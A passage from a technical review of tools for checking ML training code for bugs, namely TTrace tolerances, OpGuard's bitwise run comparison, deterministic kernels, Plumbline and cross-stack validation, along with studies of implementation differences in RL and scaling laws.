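Small corruptions can get through because the relative error is measured over the whole tensor. Suppose a gradient tensor has a million entries of similar size and a bug sets *k* of them to zero. The relative error is √(*k* / 1,000,000), which reaches bfloat16's ε only when *k* is about 61. Zeroing three entries gives an error of 0.0017, about a fifth of ε. If the corruption happens on one chip and the software averages gradients across many, the error shrinks further. Comparing entries one at a time would reveal the three zeros, but the tester would need a tolerance wide enough for the most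 extreme rounding error among a million entries.

Zhou and colleagues built OpGuard, a rival tool that looks for exact matches, so they had an interest in the outcome. They also adapted TTrace to most of the cases themselves. The faults were unusually hard, since engineers had turned to OpGuard only after simpler checks failed, whereas most of TTrace's known bugs came from public reports. For these reasons, 11 out of 20 is a poor estimate of how often TTrace would catch a typical bug.

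Some of the 20 cases would not count as bugs under TTrace's definition. In one, a different network layout changed the order in which chips added numbers. In another, two versions of the same optimizer accumulated numbers differently. A method designed to accept rounding differences should let such cases pass if their effects are small.

A test of the first iteration would miss other faults at any tolerance because they started later. Six of the 20 first appeared after step 30, and three of those six after step 3,000.

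### Trained weights

The smoothness theorem applies to newly initialized weights, which training then changes. Attention also has no Lipschitz constant that holds for every possible input, so proving a bound requires limiting the inputs. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) derives a bound of the form C√n, where *n* is the number of tokens in the text and *C* depends on the attention layer's weights and on how large the values representing a token can be. Lengthening a text from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens raises this bound tenfold, and training could raise *C* too.

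This is consistent with TTrace's finding that text length hardly mattered. The bound covers the worst possible change to the input, while TTrace used random changes, which are unlikely to point in the worst direction. But it does mean that smoothness at the start of training doesn't guarantee smoothness later.

The perturbation method does not rely on the theorem, so testers can check this by loading a late checkpoint into both programs and measuring the tolerances again. If the trained layers magnify small changes more, the tolerances widen to match. Correct code should still pass, but the test will miss more bugs.

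Ekka applied TTrace's idea to software that serves finished models, and the faulty components stood out clearly from nearly all the correct ones. This is encouraging, but the result covers only the forward pass, and the separation could be less clear for gradients late in training.

### Models that route tokens among experts

Many large language models use a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. When two scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in them can send a token to a different expert, and no Lipschitz constant can bound the resulting jump in the layer's output.

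*MoE Numeric Parity* (2026) gives an example in which one program scores two experts 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.49 and 0.51. Once the programs use different experts, the numerical drift between them grows exponentially instead of linearly. Fireworks AI encountered this problem while preparing the model Kimi K2.5 for users, when rounding errors compounded through 61 layers and the routing amplified them. Rounding in a single layer would rarely move a score by as much as 0.02, but a model chooses experts for thousands of tokens in dozens of layers, so some pairs of scores will be much closer than that.

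A single changed choice, such as which expert a token goes to, can add as much error to a layer's output as all the ordinary rounding in that layer. Suppose one token in a batch of 4,096 goes to a different expert, and the change in its output is as large as the output itself. If all tokens have outputs of similar size, the layer's relative error is √(1/4,096), or 0.0156, which is 2ε in bfloat16. With 16 such tokens, the error is 8ε.

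The altered input in TTrace's second reference run can cause the same kind of jump, but it may affect different tokens or a different number of them. If the altered input changes no choices, a correct candidate that changes a few may look faulty. If it changes 16 choices, a real bug with an error of 5ε could fall within the tolerance. Repeating the measurement with several random perturbations would show how much the tolerance varies.

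The tests of TTrace included mixture-of-experts models, and TTrace detected a known bug that left the router's weights unsynchronized between chips. But this one detection doesn't show how often correct code would cause a false alarm in such models.

Overwriting each module's input reduces the problem, because every layer then starts from the same numbers in both programs and a changed choice in one layer cannot affect the next. A tester could also give both programs the same list of expert choices and compare the routers' scores separately. The scores change smoothly even where the choice does not, so a measured tolerance suits them. The code that turns scores into choices would then need its own test, for example on scores far enough apart that rounding cannot change the choice.

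## Can two training runs be made to match bit for bit?

Any test that tolerates small differences between two runs will miss errors smaller than the tolerance. If engineers could remove every harmless difference, they could set the tolerance to zero, and a single wrong bit would reveal a fault. Few developers control their training stack that closely, but several large laboratories now do, and ByteDance uses exact matching to debug its production runs.

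### Repeatable training at Google

An early example is PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that Google announced in 2022. Its engineers built the training pipeline so that resuming from any checkpoint gave bitwise identical results. According to Zhou and colleagues, this required tight constraints on the entire hardware and software stack, which are rare outside such custom-built systems. Upgrading one library or changing one kernel can break the match.

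Exact repetition makes odd events easier to investigate. Suppose the loss jumps and engineers rerun that step from a checkpoint. If the rerun repeats the jump exactly, the cause is probably in the software, the data or the design of the model. If the numbers change, something outside the program changed, and the most likely cause is a faulty chip. In ordinary training, the numbers would change slightly even without a fault, so engineers would learn much less from the rerun.

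Google continued this practice with its Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) reports that fully deterministic infrastructure helped engineers quickly find root causes, including hardware failures, while they were developing the largest model. In a later run described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system immediately repeated any step whose metrics looked suspicious and compared checksums from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or roughly one corrupted step in 6,700. Without exact replay, it would have been hard to tell these steps from the other 94%, which were not hardware faults.

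### What OpGuard compares

OpGuard, which researchers at the University of Michigan and ByteDance presented in July 2026, applies exact matching to pairs of runs whose code may differ. Zhou and colleagues distinguish three levels of agreement. At the weakest, two runs have statistically similar accuracy or loss curves. At the next, their tensors agree within a tolerance, as in TTrace. At the strongest, every bit is the same.

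OpGuard treats each run as a sequence of boundaries, the points where one component of the model passes a tensor to the next. It pairs the boundaries of the two runs in order, matching only those that belong to the same component and leaving out any without a partner. If T(a_i) and T(b_i) are the tensors at the *i*th pair, OpGuard looks for the largest *k* such that

T(a_i) = T(b_i) in every bit, for all i ≤ k

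These *k* pairs are the longest identical prefix, and the search for the fault starts at pair *k* + 1. If the runs agree on 4,000 pairs and differ at the next, the fault lies in the component just before that boundary or in something it read, such as a stored weight. Engineers can ignore later tensors, which may differ only because the error carried forward. Small differences grow during training and make late comparisons hard to interpret, but that growth does not affect this search.

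### Which differences OpGuard removes

The method works only if correct runs match. OpGuard fixes most of the ordinary sources of variation and deliberately leaves one group free:

| Source of variation | What OpGuard does | Likely meaning of a remaining mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds, dropout, order of the data | Fixes them | The data or settings differ |
| Kernels in frameworks and vendor libraries | Selects deterministic versions, turns off autotuning and uses the same number formats | The versions or settings differ, or the library has a bug |
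| Sums across chips | Fixes the algorithm, the network layout and the grouping of tensors | A chip is faulty |
| Custom kernels and the timing of threads | Leaves them free | The kernel has a bug |

When the two runs start from a checkpoint, OpGuard also restores everything that affects later steps: the random-number state, the optimizer's records, the position in the data and the counters that drive the learning-rate schedule.

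The last row of the table reflects Zhou and colleagues' strict view that a correct kernel gives the same bits whichever thread finishes first. They want OpGuard to expose any kernel that doesn't. This catches races, missing synchronization and reads of uninitialized memory. But OpGuard would also flag kernels that many engineers would accept, such as a custom kernel that uses atomic additions but is accurate to within rounding on every run.

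### Finding the first mismatch

OpGuard first runs each program for a few steps and records the Python calls and the kernels they launch. It discards calls from inside compilers and vendor libraries, then keeps the lowest-level operations that appear in the model's own code, such as a linear layer or a normalization. The boundaries of these operations are where it compares the two programs. Comparing individual kernels would fail because one program may fuse two kernels that the other runs separately, and comparing whole layers would leave too much code to search. In eight workloads, the automatically chosen boundaries covered 95% to 100% of all kernels. Boundaries that engineers had picked by hand for two workloads covered only 33% and 45%.

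Storing every tensor would make training about 3,000 times slower. OpGuard instead reduces each tensor to a 32-bit fingerprint with the XOR operation, which records whether each bit position contains an odd or even number of ones. For example, the four-bit words 1010, 0110 and 0001 give the fingerprint 1101, and flipping the last bit of the second word changes the fingerprint to 1100. Any single flipped bit changes the fingerprint, whereas an ordinary sum can lose a small change to rounding. A random corruption of many bits goes undetected with a probability of 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion.

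The fingerprint can miss two kinds of error. Because XOR ignores order, swapping the first two words still gives 1101. A bug that put tokens in the wrong order would pass at that boundary, though it would usually change a later tensor, once the model combined each token with its neighbours. Two identical changes also cancel out. Zhou and colleagues saw this cancellation once, in a model that stored two identical copies of an embedding table. They judged the risk acceptable because XOR takes little enough compute to run at many boundaries, and engineers can save full tensors from a small region if they suspect such a fault.

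The next task is to line up the two logs, which rarely match entry for entry. In a mixture-of-experts layer, for example, one program might send tokens to the experts, normalize, run the experts and combine their outputs. The other might run the experts before the normalization and fuse the normalization with a change of number format. OpGuard first looks for anchors, boundaries that are unmistakable in both logs, and uses them to cut the logs into short windows. Within each window it uses dynamic programming, as biologists do when they align DNA sequences:

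D(u, v) = max{ D(u−1, v−1) + match, D(u−1, v) + gap, D(u, v−1) + gap }

D(u, v) is the best score for aligning the first *u* entries of one log with the first *v* of the other, "match" is the reward for a plausible pair, and "gap" is the penalty for leaving an entry out. Two entries can form a pair only if they have the same component, tensor shape, number format and chip. OpGuard then follows the paired entries until their fingerprints differ, and confirms a suspected mismatch by comparing the full tensors once. In a test on nine pairs of logs, it reached the expected operation every time, even though 7.4% of the entries in one case had no partner.

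### A race in an embedding kernel

One incident at ByteDance began with an alert about the size of the gradients in a vision-language model, more than 3,000 steps into a run on about a thousand GPUs. Expert developers spent five days repeating the run, changing settings and swapping kernels, but did not find the cause.

The fault was a race condition in the kernel that summed the gradients for the embedding table's rows during the backward pass. This kernel ran only when the chip had at most 3,072 tokens to look up, and it failed only on rare patterns of tokens. At step 3,080, one GPU calculated a few wrong numbers, and the optimizer wrote them into the embedding table. In the next forward pass, the model read the damaged rows and the error spread to other chips.

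The loss was identical to that of a correct run until step 3,081, when it differed by 0.00001, on a loss between 4 and 5. That difference is hundreds of times smaller than the typical spread of final losses among correct runs, so no reasonable tolerance on the loss would have caught the error. By the time the two loss curves had visibly separated, most GPUs held wrong tensors. The symptom also appeared at different steps and in different layers across reruns. Developers concentrated on the forward pass, where they saw the symptom, but the error came from the preceding backward pass.

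An early version of OpGuard did not cover this kind of backward kernel, so it reported the next operation that read the damaged table. That was close enough for the engineers to trace the fault. They overrode the suspect gradient with one line of code, which made the runs match again, and one more test identified the kernel. It was part of PyTorch, and the bug had been there for seven years. When the same fault appeared near step 1,535 of a later run, the engineers already knew where to look.

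Zhou and colleagues put the diagnosis time at 15 minutes, but this isn't directly comparable with the five days, which run from the opening of the ticket to a proposed fix. The 15 minutes are an engineer's estimate of the time spent opening OpGuard's display, inspecting the first mismatch and confirming it, excluding the machine time for the runs. OpGuard still greatly reduces the attention needed from experts.

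Both runs in this comparison used the same code, so OpGuard could expose the race only because the race's outcome varied between them. If the kernel had corrupted the same rows in the same way every time, the two runs would have matched exactly.

### Twenty production faults

Zhou and colleagues evaluated OpGuard on 20 production faults, including the embedding race. In each case, OpGuard identified either the faulty operation or the first operation that used its output. The table shows some of the cases with recorded times.

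| Fault | First mismatch | Reference run | Diagnosis by hand | Reading OpGuard's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty chip flips a bit and sends a token to the wrong expert | Step 4,232 | Same code | 14 days | 30 minutes |
| A kernel reads shared memory too early | Step 220 | Same code | 8 days | 5 minutes |
| Saved activations return to the GPU too late | Step 1 | Earlier version | 2 days | 20 minutes |
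| Two variables share a name, which resets the optimizer's step count | Step 1 | Different setting | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| Two stacks sort expert choices into different numbers of bins | Step 1 | Another stack | 4 hours | 5 minutes |

The misdirected token shows why the order of events matters. The run crashed in the backward pass, where two tensors had incompatible shapes, and nothing about the crash suggested an error in choosing experts. OpGuard found the flipped bit in the forward pass, and engineers followed the trace through about 30 operations to the first tensor with the wrong shape. They spent most of the half hour testing the chip to confirm that the hardware was at fault.

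In nine of the 20 cases, the reference was a second run of the same code. In the others, the reference run used a different setting (five cases), an earlier version of the code (two) or a different training stack (four). Only in those last four did the code being compared differ by more than 10,000 lines. Much of OpGuard's record therefore comes from checking whether a program gives the same result twice, which can reveal races and failing chips but not a mistake that the program makes every time.

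Teams that applied OpGuard to a new model or type of hardware usually saw two to ten false alarms at first. Typical causes were padding that no later operation reads and scratch memory with undefined contents. An engineer could recognise each one in two or three minutes and add a one-line rule to ignore it. Zhou and colleagues report no false alarms in the 20 cases after this initial work. But engineers already knew something was wrong in all 20, so the result doesn't show how often OpGuard would interrupt a healthy run.

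OpGuard located the first faulty operation in eight of ten bug reports from open-source projects, including Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. Four of these were old, unresolved issues in which the public discussion had settled on a wrong or incomplete explanation. In one of the two failures, a mistake in preparing the inputs came before the first operation that the two versions shared. In the other, DeepSpeed took an extra optimizer step during setup, and OpGuard could report only that the losses differed.

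An ablation study, in which the researchers removed parts of OpGuard one at a time, suggests that its coverage matters most:

| Change to OpGuard | Faults still located exactly, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Only 40 hand-placed checks | 2 |
| No determinism controls, tolerance of 10⁻³ | 7 |
| No determinism controls, tolerance of 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| A sum in place of the XOR fingerprint | 14 |
| All GPU work synchronized while recording | 16 |

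The two rows with a tolerance change both the noise and the tolerance, so they can't show how much harm each does. The four faults missing from the last row stopped occurring altogether, because synchronizing the GPU changed the timing they depended on.

OpGuard's usual debugging mode makes training 25% to 44% slower. To save time, it skips checks on basic operations that engineers trust, including matrix multiplications. Checking every boundary makes training 78% to 94% slower. These slowdowns hardly changed between 8 and 512 chips, so scale is not the main obstacle to using OpGuard.

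### Catching faulty chips

Exact comparison also finds silent data corruption, a wrong result that faulty hardware produces without an error signal. OpGuard's mode for this runs alongside production training. It checks only the tensors that chips exchange and slows training by at most about 1%. The mode has detected 21 faulty machines, all of which had passed the vendors' health checks before the job started. Engineers confirmed each fault with targeted stress tests.

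Vendor checks usually report only that a device is unhealthy, whereas OpGuard also identifies the operation that failed. This is useful because hardware faults in training often look exactly like software faults, as *SDCs in the Wild* reports from experience at ByteDance.

Some of these comparisons don't need a second run. In data parallelism, every copy of the model should hold the same weights after each update. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, describes periodically hashing the weights in each copy and checking that the hashes match. This check exposed a machine whose arithmetic errors drove the size of the gradients to about a million. The machine had also been used in earlier runs, where its effects were subtle because the numbers inside the model were smaller.

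The hashes also exposed software faults. The code that saved and reloaded the optimizer left two of its constants in 64-bit precision on one copy and 32-bit on the others. For a constant such as 0.95, the difference is about 0.00000001. An error that small would pass a tolerance check and not show in the loss curve, but the copies would slowly drift apart. But all the copies run the same program, so a mistake in the model or the loss would affect them equally and the hashes would still match.

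Meituan's engineers used a third kind of check while training LongCat-Flash, a language model with 560 billion weights. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), they repeated part of the backward pass of attention on the same chip and treated any changed bit as a possible hardware fault. This catches a chip that fails intermittently, but detecting a chip that makes the same mistake twice requires comparing copies on different chips.

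### What determinism costs

Simple deterministic kernels are often slow. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, processes up to 37.9% less data per second than the ordinary one. Cores have to add their results in a fixed order, so some wait while others finish. Rearranging the work to reduce this waiting made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast as before.

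Developers who rewrite their kernels can remove more of the slowdown. Training on tens of thousands of accelerators, Meituan made every calculation and every exchange between chips deterministic, so that repeating any step gave the same loss to the last bit. One standard operation for gathering gradients ran up to 50 times slower in its deterministic form because a single processing unit did all the additions in sequence. Meituan's version has all units add parts of the total in a fixed hierarchy, and it runs as fast as the nondeterministic one. Its deterministic backward pass for attention reached 95% of the ordinary speed.

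DeepSeek made similar changes for its V4 models, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In the backward pass of attention, atomic additions had let many cores update the same gradient in any order. DeepSeek gave each core its own buffer and added up the buffers in a fixed order. In the mixture-of-experts layers, several chips had competed for places in a receiving chip's memory, so DeepSeek set the order of the tokens beforehand and gave each sending chip a separate area of that memory. Its kernels also return the same bits for a token regardless of what else is in the batch. DeepSeek describes the overall slowdown as minimal. It values determinism partly because determinism helps engineers trace a sudden jump in the loss to its numerical cause.

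Other software for the same models doesn't automatically share this property, as AMD's trouble with DeepSeek-V4 in its own toolkit showed.

Exact agreement between different kinds of hardware takes more computing time. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small open language model whose whole pretraining run is reproducible across CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It reports that the model's matrix multiplications were several times slower than the standard PyTorch ones. That slowdown may be acceptable for a model with about a billion weights, but it would be very expensive for a frontier model.

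### Is nondeterminism solved?

These projects show that exact reproducibility is practical at scale, contrary to common belief. A laboratory that writes its own kernels can repeat a very large training run bit for bit, but nondeterminism may still be a problem for testers.

Several of OpGuard's 20 faults were failures to control numerical variation between runs. In one, nobody had set the flag that makes the backward pass of attention deterministic, and in another, two stacks rounded to bfloat16 at different points. The two cases that would not count as bugs under TTrace's definition, the changed network layout and the two versions of an optimizer, were also failures of this kind. Engineers spent three days on the unset flag and three on the network layout before using OpGuard. Under OpGuard's own rules, runs with different orders of addition between chips are different configurations and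 should not be compared, so it is odd to count the network layout as a bug. After an exact test locates where two runs diverge, someone still has to decide whether the difference matters.

Matching the scale of the original job is harder. Engineers prefer to replay a fault on fewer machines than the original job used, and did so in 12 of the 20 diagnoses. But a smaller run has different memory pressure and timing, and it may leave out the machine that caused the fault. Zhou and colleagues describe a fault that occurred on 1,024 machines but disappeared in a replay on 512, because the faulty machine was not among them. Of the six faults that first appeared after step 30, engineers diagnosed five at full scale. A small replay that shows no fault is therefore only weak evidence that a large run has none. Yet few developers can afford to set aside a whole frontier cluster for debugging.

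Determinism also doesn't make a result accurate. Meituan compared two implementations of matrix multiplication with a more precise CPU calculation, measuring errors in units of the last digit the format can store. For one matrix shape, the largest error was about 82,000 units in the first implementation and 9 in the second. (Such counts can become very large when the exact answer is close to zero.) Both implementations could repeat their own results exactly despite this difference in accuracy. Meituan also found that switching implementations of an operation could change the training loss by as little as 0.0001 to 0.001 but move benchmark scores by more than five percentage points. Benchmark scores vary considerably between correct runs, so this alone doesn't prove that the choice of implementation caused the change, but it is a reason not to dismiss small numerical differences.

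### Exactness against independence

Two programs written to the same specification match exactly only if they also use the same number formats, round at the same points, apply the same form of each formula and add numbers in the same order. Two teams working separately would almost never make all the same choices, so someone has to deliberately match one program to the other.

DeepSeek gets bit-for-bit matches when it tests new kernels against older, hand-written ones. Its engineers adjusted the compiler to simplify formulas the same way NVIDIA's does, and they can fix the layout of the data so that the additions happen in the same order. Meituan's later *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes aligning the order of addition in two methods of sending tokens to experts until both gave the same loss to the last bit. A match like this is very strong evidence that the new code does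 what the old code did, including any errors the old code made.

Making two runs match sometimes removes the code that most needs testing. Tensor parallelism changes the order of addition, so to compare runs that divide the model differently, OpGuard can switch to a simulation in which every chip carries out the whole calculation. The results then match exactly, which helped to explain an open-source bug in which the vocabulary size changed with the number of chips. But the simulation replaces the divided embedding and matrix layers with undivided versions. TTrace detected a wrong embedding mask in the code for a divided embedding, which a simulated run would never execute. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) pursues exact agreement across ways of dividing the model in reinforcement learning.

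Even without such replacements, comparing two runs won't reveal an error in a kernel that both use. Two deterministic runs of a trainer with the gradient-accumulation bug would agree on every tensor at every step, and both would be wrong. Open-1B's runs agree across very different chips, which is good evidence against a hardware fault, but they all depend on the same library of operations, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bug in that library.

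Amazon's engineers chose the opposite compromise. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that compares one training step with the model's original published code, running in 32-bit precision on a CPU. The two calculations share no kernels and no method of dividing the work, so their gradients cannot match exactly. Plumbline therefore measures two kinds of harmless variation. The first, F₁, is the relative difference between two runs of the unchanged training set-up. The second, F₂, is the difference between the reference in 16-bit and 32-bit precision. A group of weights fails if the relative error *s* of its gradient satisfies

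s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂)

If the larger of the two is 0.01, the limit is 0.04. The error from the embedding race, which spoiled a few numbers in a huge table, would probably fall far below this limit even if the race happened during the test. But Plumbline can catch a kernel that returns the same wrong gradient on every run, which OpGuard would miss if both of its runs used that kernel. Plumbline's reference is not always independent, because some frameworks train with the same published model code, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the step comparison cannot detect a bug in that code.

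Plumbline requires exact matches where a calculation has only one right answer. The training tokens and labels must equal those produced by the model's official tokenizer and text format, and a resumed run must start from exactly the saved state. Plumbline also trains for one step with a learning rate of zero, exports the model, and checks that every weight equals the original.

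## What does a second, independently written training stack reveal?

Plumbline compares training code with an independent reference for a single training step. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) made the same kind of comparison over a whole fine-tuning run, in which an already trained model trains further on a narrower set of texts. They ran the same job on two stacks that share no training code and compared them from text preparation to the last update.

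### One specification, two stacks

One stack was PyTorch with Hugging Face's libraries. The other was numbat, a framework that Tran and Dang wrote from scratch in the programming language Zig, with its own kernels and backward-pass code. Both stacks fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight language model with 596 million weights, on 168,574 clinical question-answer pairs, most from medical examinations. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the released weights unchanged and trains small matrices beside them. These matrices held about 10 million values, or 1.7% of the total.

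A single configuration file set everything that affects the arithmetic, from the learning-rate schedule to the number format, so neither stack could use its own defaults. Tran and Dang then compared the stacks at four levels, starting with the simplest because a failure at one level can explain failures at later levels.

| Level | What they compared | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Single operations, then the loss before any fine-tuning | An error in the forward pass |
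| Model loading | Every weight after each stack has read the released model | A misread file |
| Data rendering | The exact tokens each stack produces from the same record | A wrong text layout or a wrong cut-off |
| Trajectory | Held-out loss at 42 points in the run, and the size of the gradients | An error that builds up during training |

Before fine-tuning, both stacks computed a held-out loss of 3.672389 for the model. Agreement to six decimals is close to the best that float32 allows, since its machine epsilon amounts to about 0.0000004 on a number of that size. The match is strong evidence that the two stacks load the weights, prepare the text and run the forward pass in the same way. It does not test the backward pass or the optimizer, which had not yet run.

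Each stack then made one pass through the data, in 10,536 updates, and measured its loss on the same 512 held-out examples every 250 updates. The two losses differed by 0.134% on average and never by more than 0.316%. The median gradient size was also similar, at 3.238 in PyTorch and 3.240 in numbat.

### Three kinds of independence

Tran and Dang distinguish three ways implementations can be independent. Stack independence means separate kernels and separate code for the backward pass, as with PyTorch and numbat. Orchestration independence means separately written training loops that call the same kernels. Runtime independence means the programs calling those kernels are written in languages that manage memory and threads differently. The distinction helps avoid counting programs that share kernels as separate checks of those kernels. Tran and Dang called numbat from six languages, but all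 six programs used the same kernels, so together they test its arithmetic only once.

To test the training loop, they wrote two more loops on top of numbat's kernels, one in Python and one in Zig.

| Training program | Kernels | Final held-out loss | Average gap from PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | PyTorch | 2.1668 | – |
| numbat's own trainer | numbat | 2.1635 | 0.134% |
| Separate Python loop | numbat | 2.1652 | 0.060% |
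| Separate Zig loop | numbat | 2.1649 | 0.151% |

The Python loop stayed closer to PyTorch than numbat's own trainer did, although both use numbat's kernels. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from differences outside the arithmetic, such as how each program groups texts into batches.

Tran and Dang ran each program once, all with the same seed, so they do not know how much two runs of the same stack would differ. Without that figure, it is unclear whether the 0.134% difference is small. It amounts to about 0.003 in loss, well below the standard deviation of 0.0082 measured in pretraining a model with 300 million weights. But fine-tuning runs that start from the same trained model may vary much less than pretraining runs.

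The gap in loss between the two stacks changed sign 12 times in 41 opportunities, which Tran and Dang take as evidence that the difference is unbiased. But independent, unbiased differences would have changed sign about 20 times, and numbat's loss was 0.078% lower on average. A gap between two runs tends to persist from one evaluation to the next, so this pattern could be ordinary drift, but a small systematic error would look the same. The numbat run also stopped at update 8,912, when an automatic rule reacted to one noisy batch, and resumed without the optimizer's records, so at least the last seven evaluations are not a clean comparison. The agreement between the stacks makes a large fault in only one of them unlikely, but a fault that shifts the loss by 0.003 could easily remain.

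### A wrong chat template

The stacks agreed this closely only after repairs. The study found 17 faults, and the most damaging was unrelated to arithmetic.

A chat model learns from conversations written out as continuous text, with special markers between the turns, in a layout called a chat template. Qwen3's template begins the final answer with an empty block where the model's reasoning would otherwise go, a detail that is easy to leave out. The numbat run used a generic layout. Its training measurements looked healthy, but its held-out loss was 5.8% above PyTorch's. Correcting the template changed the loss by 0.15.

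Two arithmetic faults had far smaller effects. One put a LoRA matrix in the wrong place, and the other made the backward pass of a matrix multiplication misread values that were not stored consecutively in memory. Fixing them changed the loss by 0.0003, about a five-hundredth as much. Tran and Dang warn against generalizing from that ratio because it comes from a single case.

The lack of repeated runs hardly weakens the finding about the template, because 0.15 is about 50 times the average gap between the repaired stacks. It matters a great deal for the arithmetic faults, because their effect is only a tenth of that average gap and detecting it from final losses could take thousands of runs. Tran and Dang credit the trajectory comparison with exposing both arithmetic faults, but the loss alone can hardly have revealed them. The developers may have found them while looking for the cause of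 the larger gap.

Finding the wrong template did not strictly require a second training run either. Tran and Dang note that comparing the tokens from a few records takes little work, and Plumbline already checks training tokens against the model's official text format. Tests of a framework would miss the fault because each project writes its own text-formatting code on top of the framework.

### Which check found which fault

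Five of the 17 faults caused hard failures, such as running out of memory or a kernel that would not start. Tran and Dang list five kinds of check and the faults that each exposed. Comparing trajectories exposed four faults, and so did calling numbat from other languages. Testing single operations, comparing losses before training and comparing tokens exposed two each. Some faults appear under more than one check. Seven others, including a precision setting that the program read and then ignored, appear under none of the five.

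Tran and Dang reconstructed this list from their development records. They did not reintroduce each fault and run every check against it, so a check may look weak only because another one had already found the fault. The list is evidence that each kind of check can find faults, but it can't be used to rank the checks or calculate a detection rate.

The faults that Tran and Dang describe in detail were all in numbat or in programs built on it, with PyTorch as the reference. This is good evidence that a mature stack can help debug a new one. The study offers little evidence on whether writing a new stack would expose bugs in a mature one, which is what a laboratory that already has a mature stack would want to know.

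### A fault that only Go exposed

Tran and Dang found four faults when they called numbat from languages other than Python and Zig, including one that involved Go. For each operating-system thread, numbat keeps a switch that determines whether it records operations for the backward pass. Go can move a task to a different thread whenever the task calls code written in another language. A forward pass could therefore begin on a thread where the switch was on and continue on one where it was off. The program then stopped with an error, at a different layer each time. Python and Zig did not move the work between threads this way, so the earlier programs could not have triggered the fault.

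This fault stopped the program, so it was not silent, and a laboratory that runs all its training from Python might never encounter it. Another of the four left the LoRA matrices out of the evaluation. That looks like an ordinary programming mistake that could happen in any language, and a flat held-out loss revealed it. Counting all four faults therefore overstates the case for runtime independence as a separate kind of check.

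All the results come from one small model in 32-bit precision, with each run on a single graphics card. In bfloat16, rounding differences would be larger and could hide more faults. A run on one card also never executes the code that divides work among chips, where D3 and TTrace found many of their bugs. Because LoRA trains so few values, two runs can diverge less than in pretraining. The close match therefore doesn't show how closely two correct stacks would agree on a frontier model.

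Running a second framework need not be slow, at least at this scale. In a separate timing test, numbat was slightly faster than PyTorch, though that comparison leaves out the labour of writing a second framework.

### Supposedly interchangeable implementations

*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares software that other researchers already relied on, whereas Tran and Dang were checking their own new framework. It identifies 23 papers that treated different implementations of the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as equivalent.

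Their main experiment used five implementations of PPO, a common algorithm for learning by trial and error from rewards. Hundal and colleagues gave all five the same settings and trained each one five times on each of 56 Atari video games, which makes 1,400 runs. They converted the results to a common scale:

score = (average reward − reward from random play) / (human reward − reward from random play)

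A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a professional human tester. Three implementations (Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL) scored above 1 in 50% of their runs, while the other two (RLlib and Tianshou) did so in less than 15%. With 280 runs on each side, ordinary variation cannot explain this gap.

The three stronger implementations performed about equally well overall but differed significantly on nine games. With 56 tests at the usual 5% level, about three would look significant by chance. Four of the nine differences are too clear to plausibly be due to chance.

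Hundal and colleagues read the source code to find the causes. One was the maximum length of a game. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL stopped each game after 108,000 frames, while Baselines, the original implementation, let it continue. In the game Atlantis, Baselines averaged about 2,088,000 points, against 881,000 and 946,000 for the other two. With the same limit, its average fell to 848,000. This change removed the significant differences in three of the nine games. The programs also limited and averaged their gradients differently, but turning these features off did not noticeably change the results. Developers of two of the libraries later found two more inconsistencies that might explain the differences in the remaining six games.

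Tianshou's developers traced its low scores to a misleading code example they had published with the library. Like the wrong chat template, this fault was outside the learning algorithm, but it still lowered the scores of anyone who followed the example. Nobody has explained RLlib's low scores.

To test whether the choice of implementation could change a study's conclusions, Hundal and colleagues repeated three experiments from a 2017 paper on another algorithm, DDPG. The paper recommended settings for making a simulated animal run. With a different implementation, two of the three recommendations did not hold. The recommended network did no better than a smaller one, and leaving the rewards unscaled had no advantage over the alternatives. The recommended batch size of 128 was still the best.

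Hundal and colleagues say the two outcomes "flipped", which is a little strong, because in both cases a clear winner became a tie. Five runs per setting may also be too few to detect a modest difference. Still, a researcher who followed the recommendations using the other implementation would have had no good reason to expect the promised benefit.

### Two scaling laws

Whole research pipelines can disagree as well. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes scaling laws as formulas for how the training loss falls as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power. Developers use them to decide how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. The best model size *N* grows with the budget *C* roughly as

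N ∝ C^a

Training cost is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens, so the best amount of text grows as C^(1−a).

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated *a* at 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put it at about 0.5. If the computing budget grows a hundredfold, an exponent of 0.73 implies making the model 29 times as large and training it on 3.5 times as much text, while an exponent of 0.5 implies increasing both tenfold. The 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights but trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and about 20 tokens per weight, later outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same computing budget.

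The disagreement showed that at least one law was wrong for general use, but not why. To find the cause, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues analysed over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They trained models with 5 million to 901 million weights on two collections of text. They first imitated the 2020 set-up, then changed it in stages until they obtained the 2022 result.

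| Set-up | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the last layer's computing cost | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.574 |
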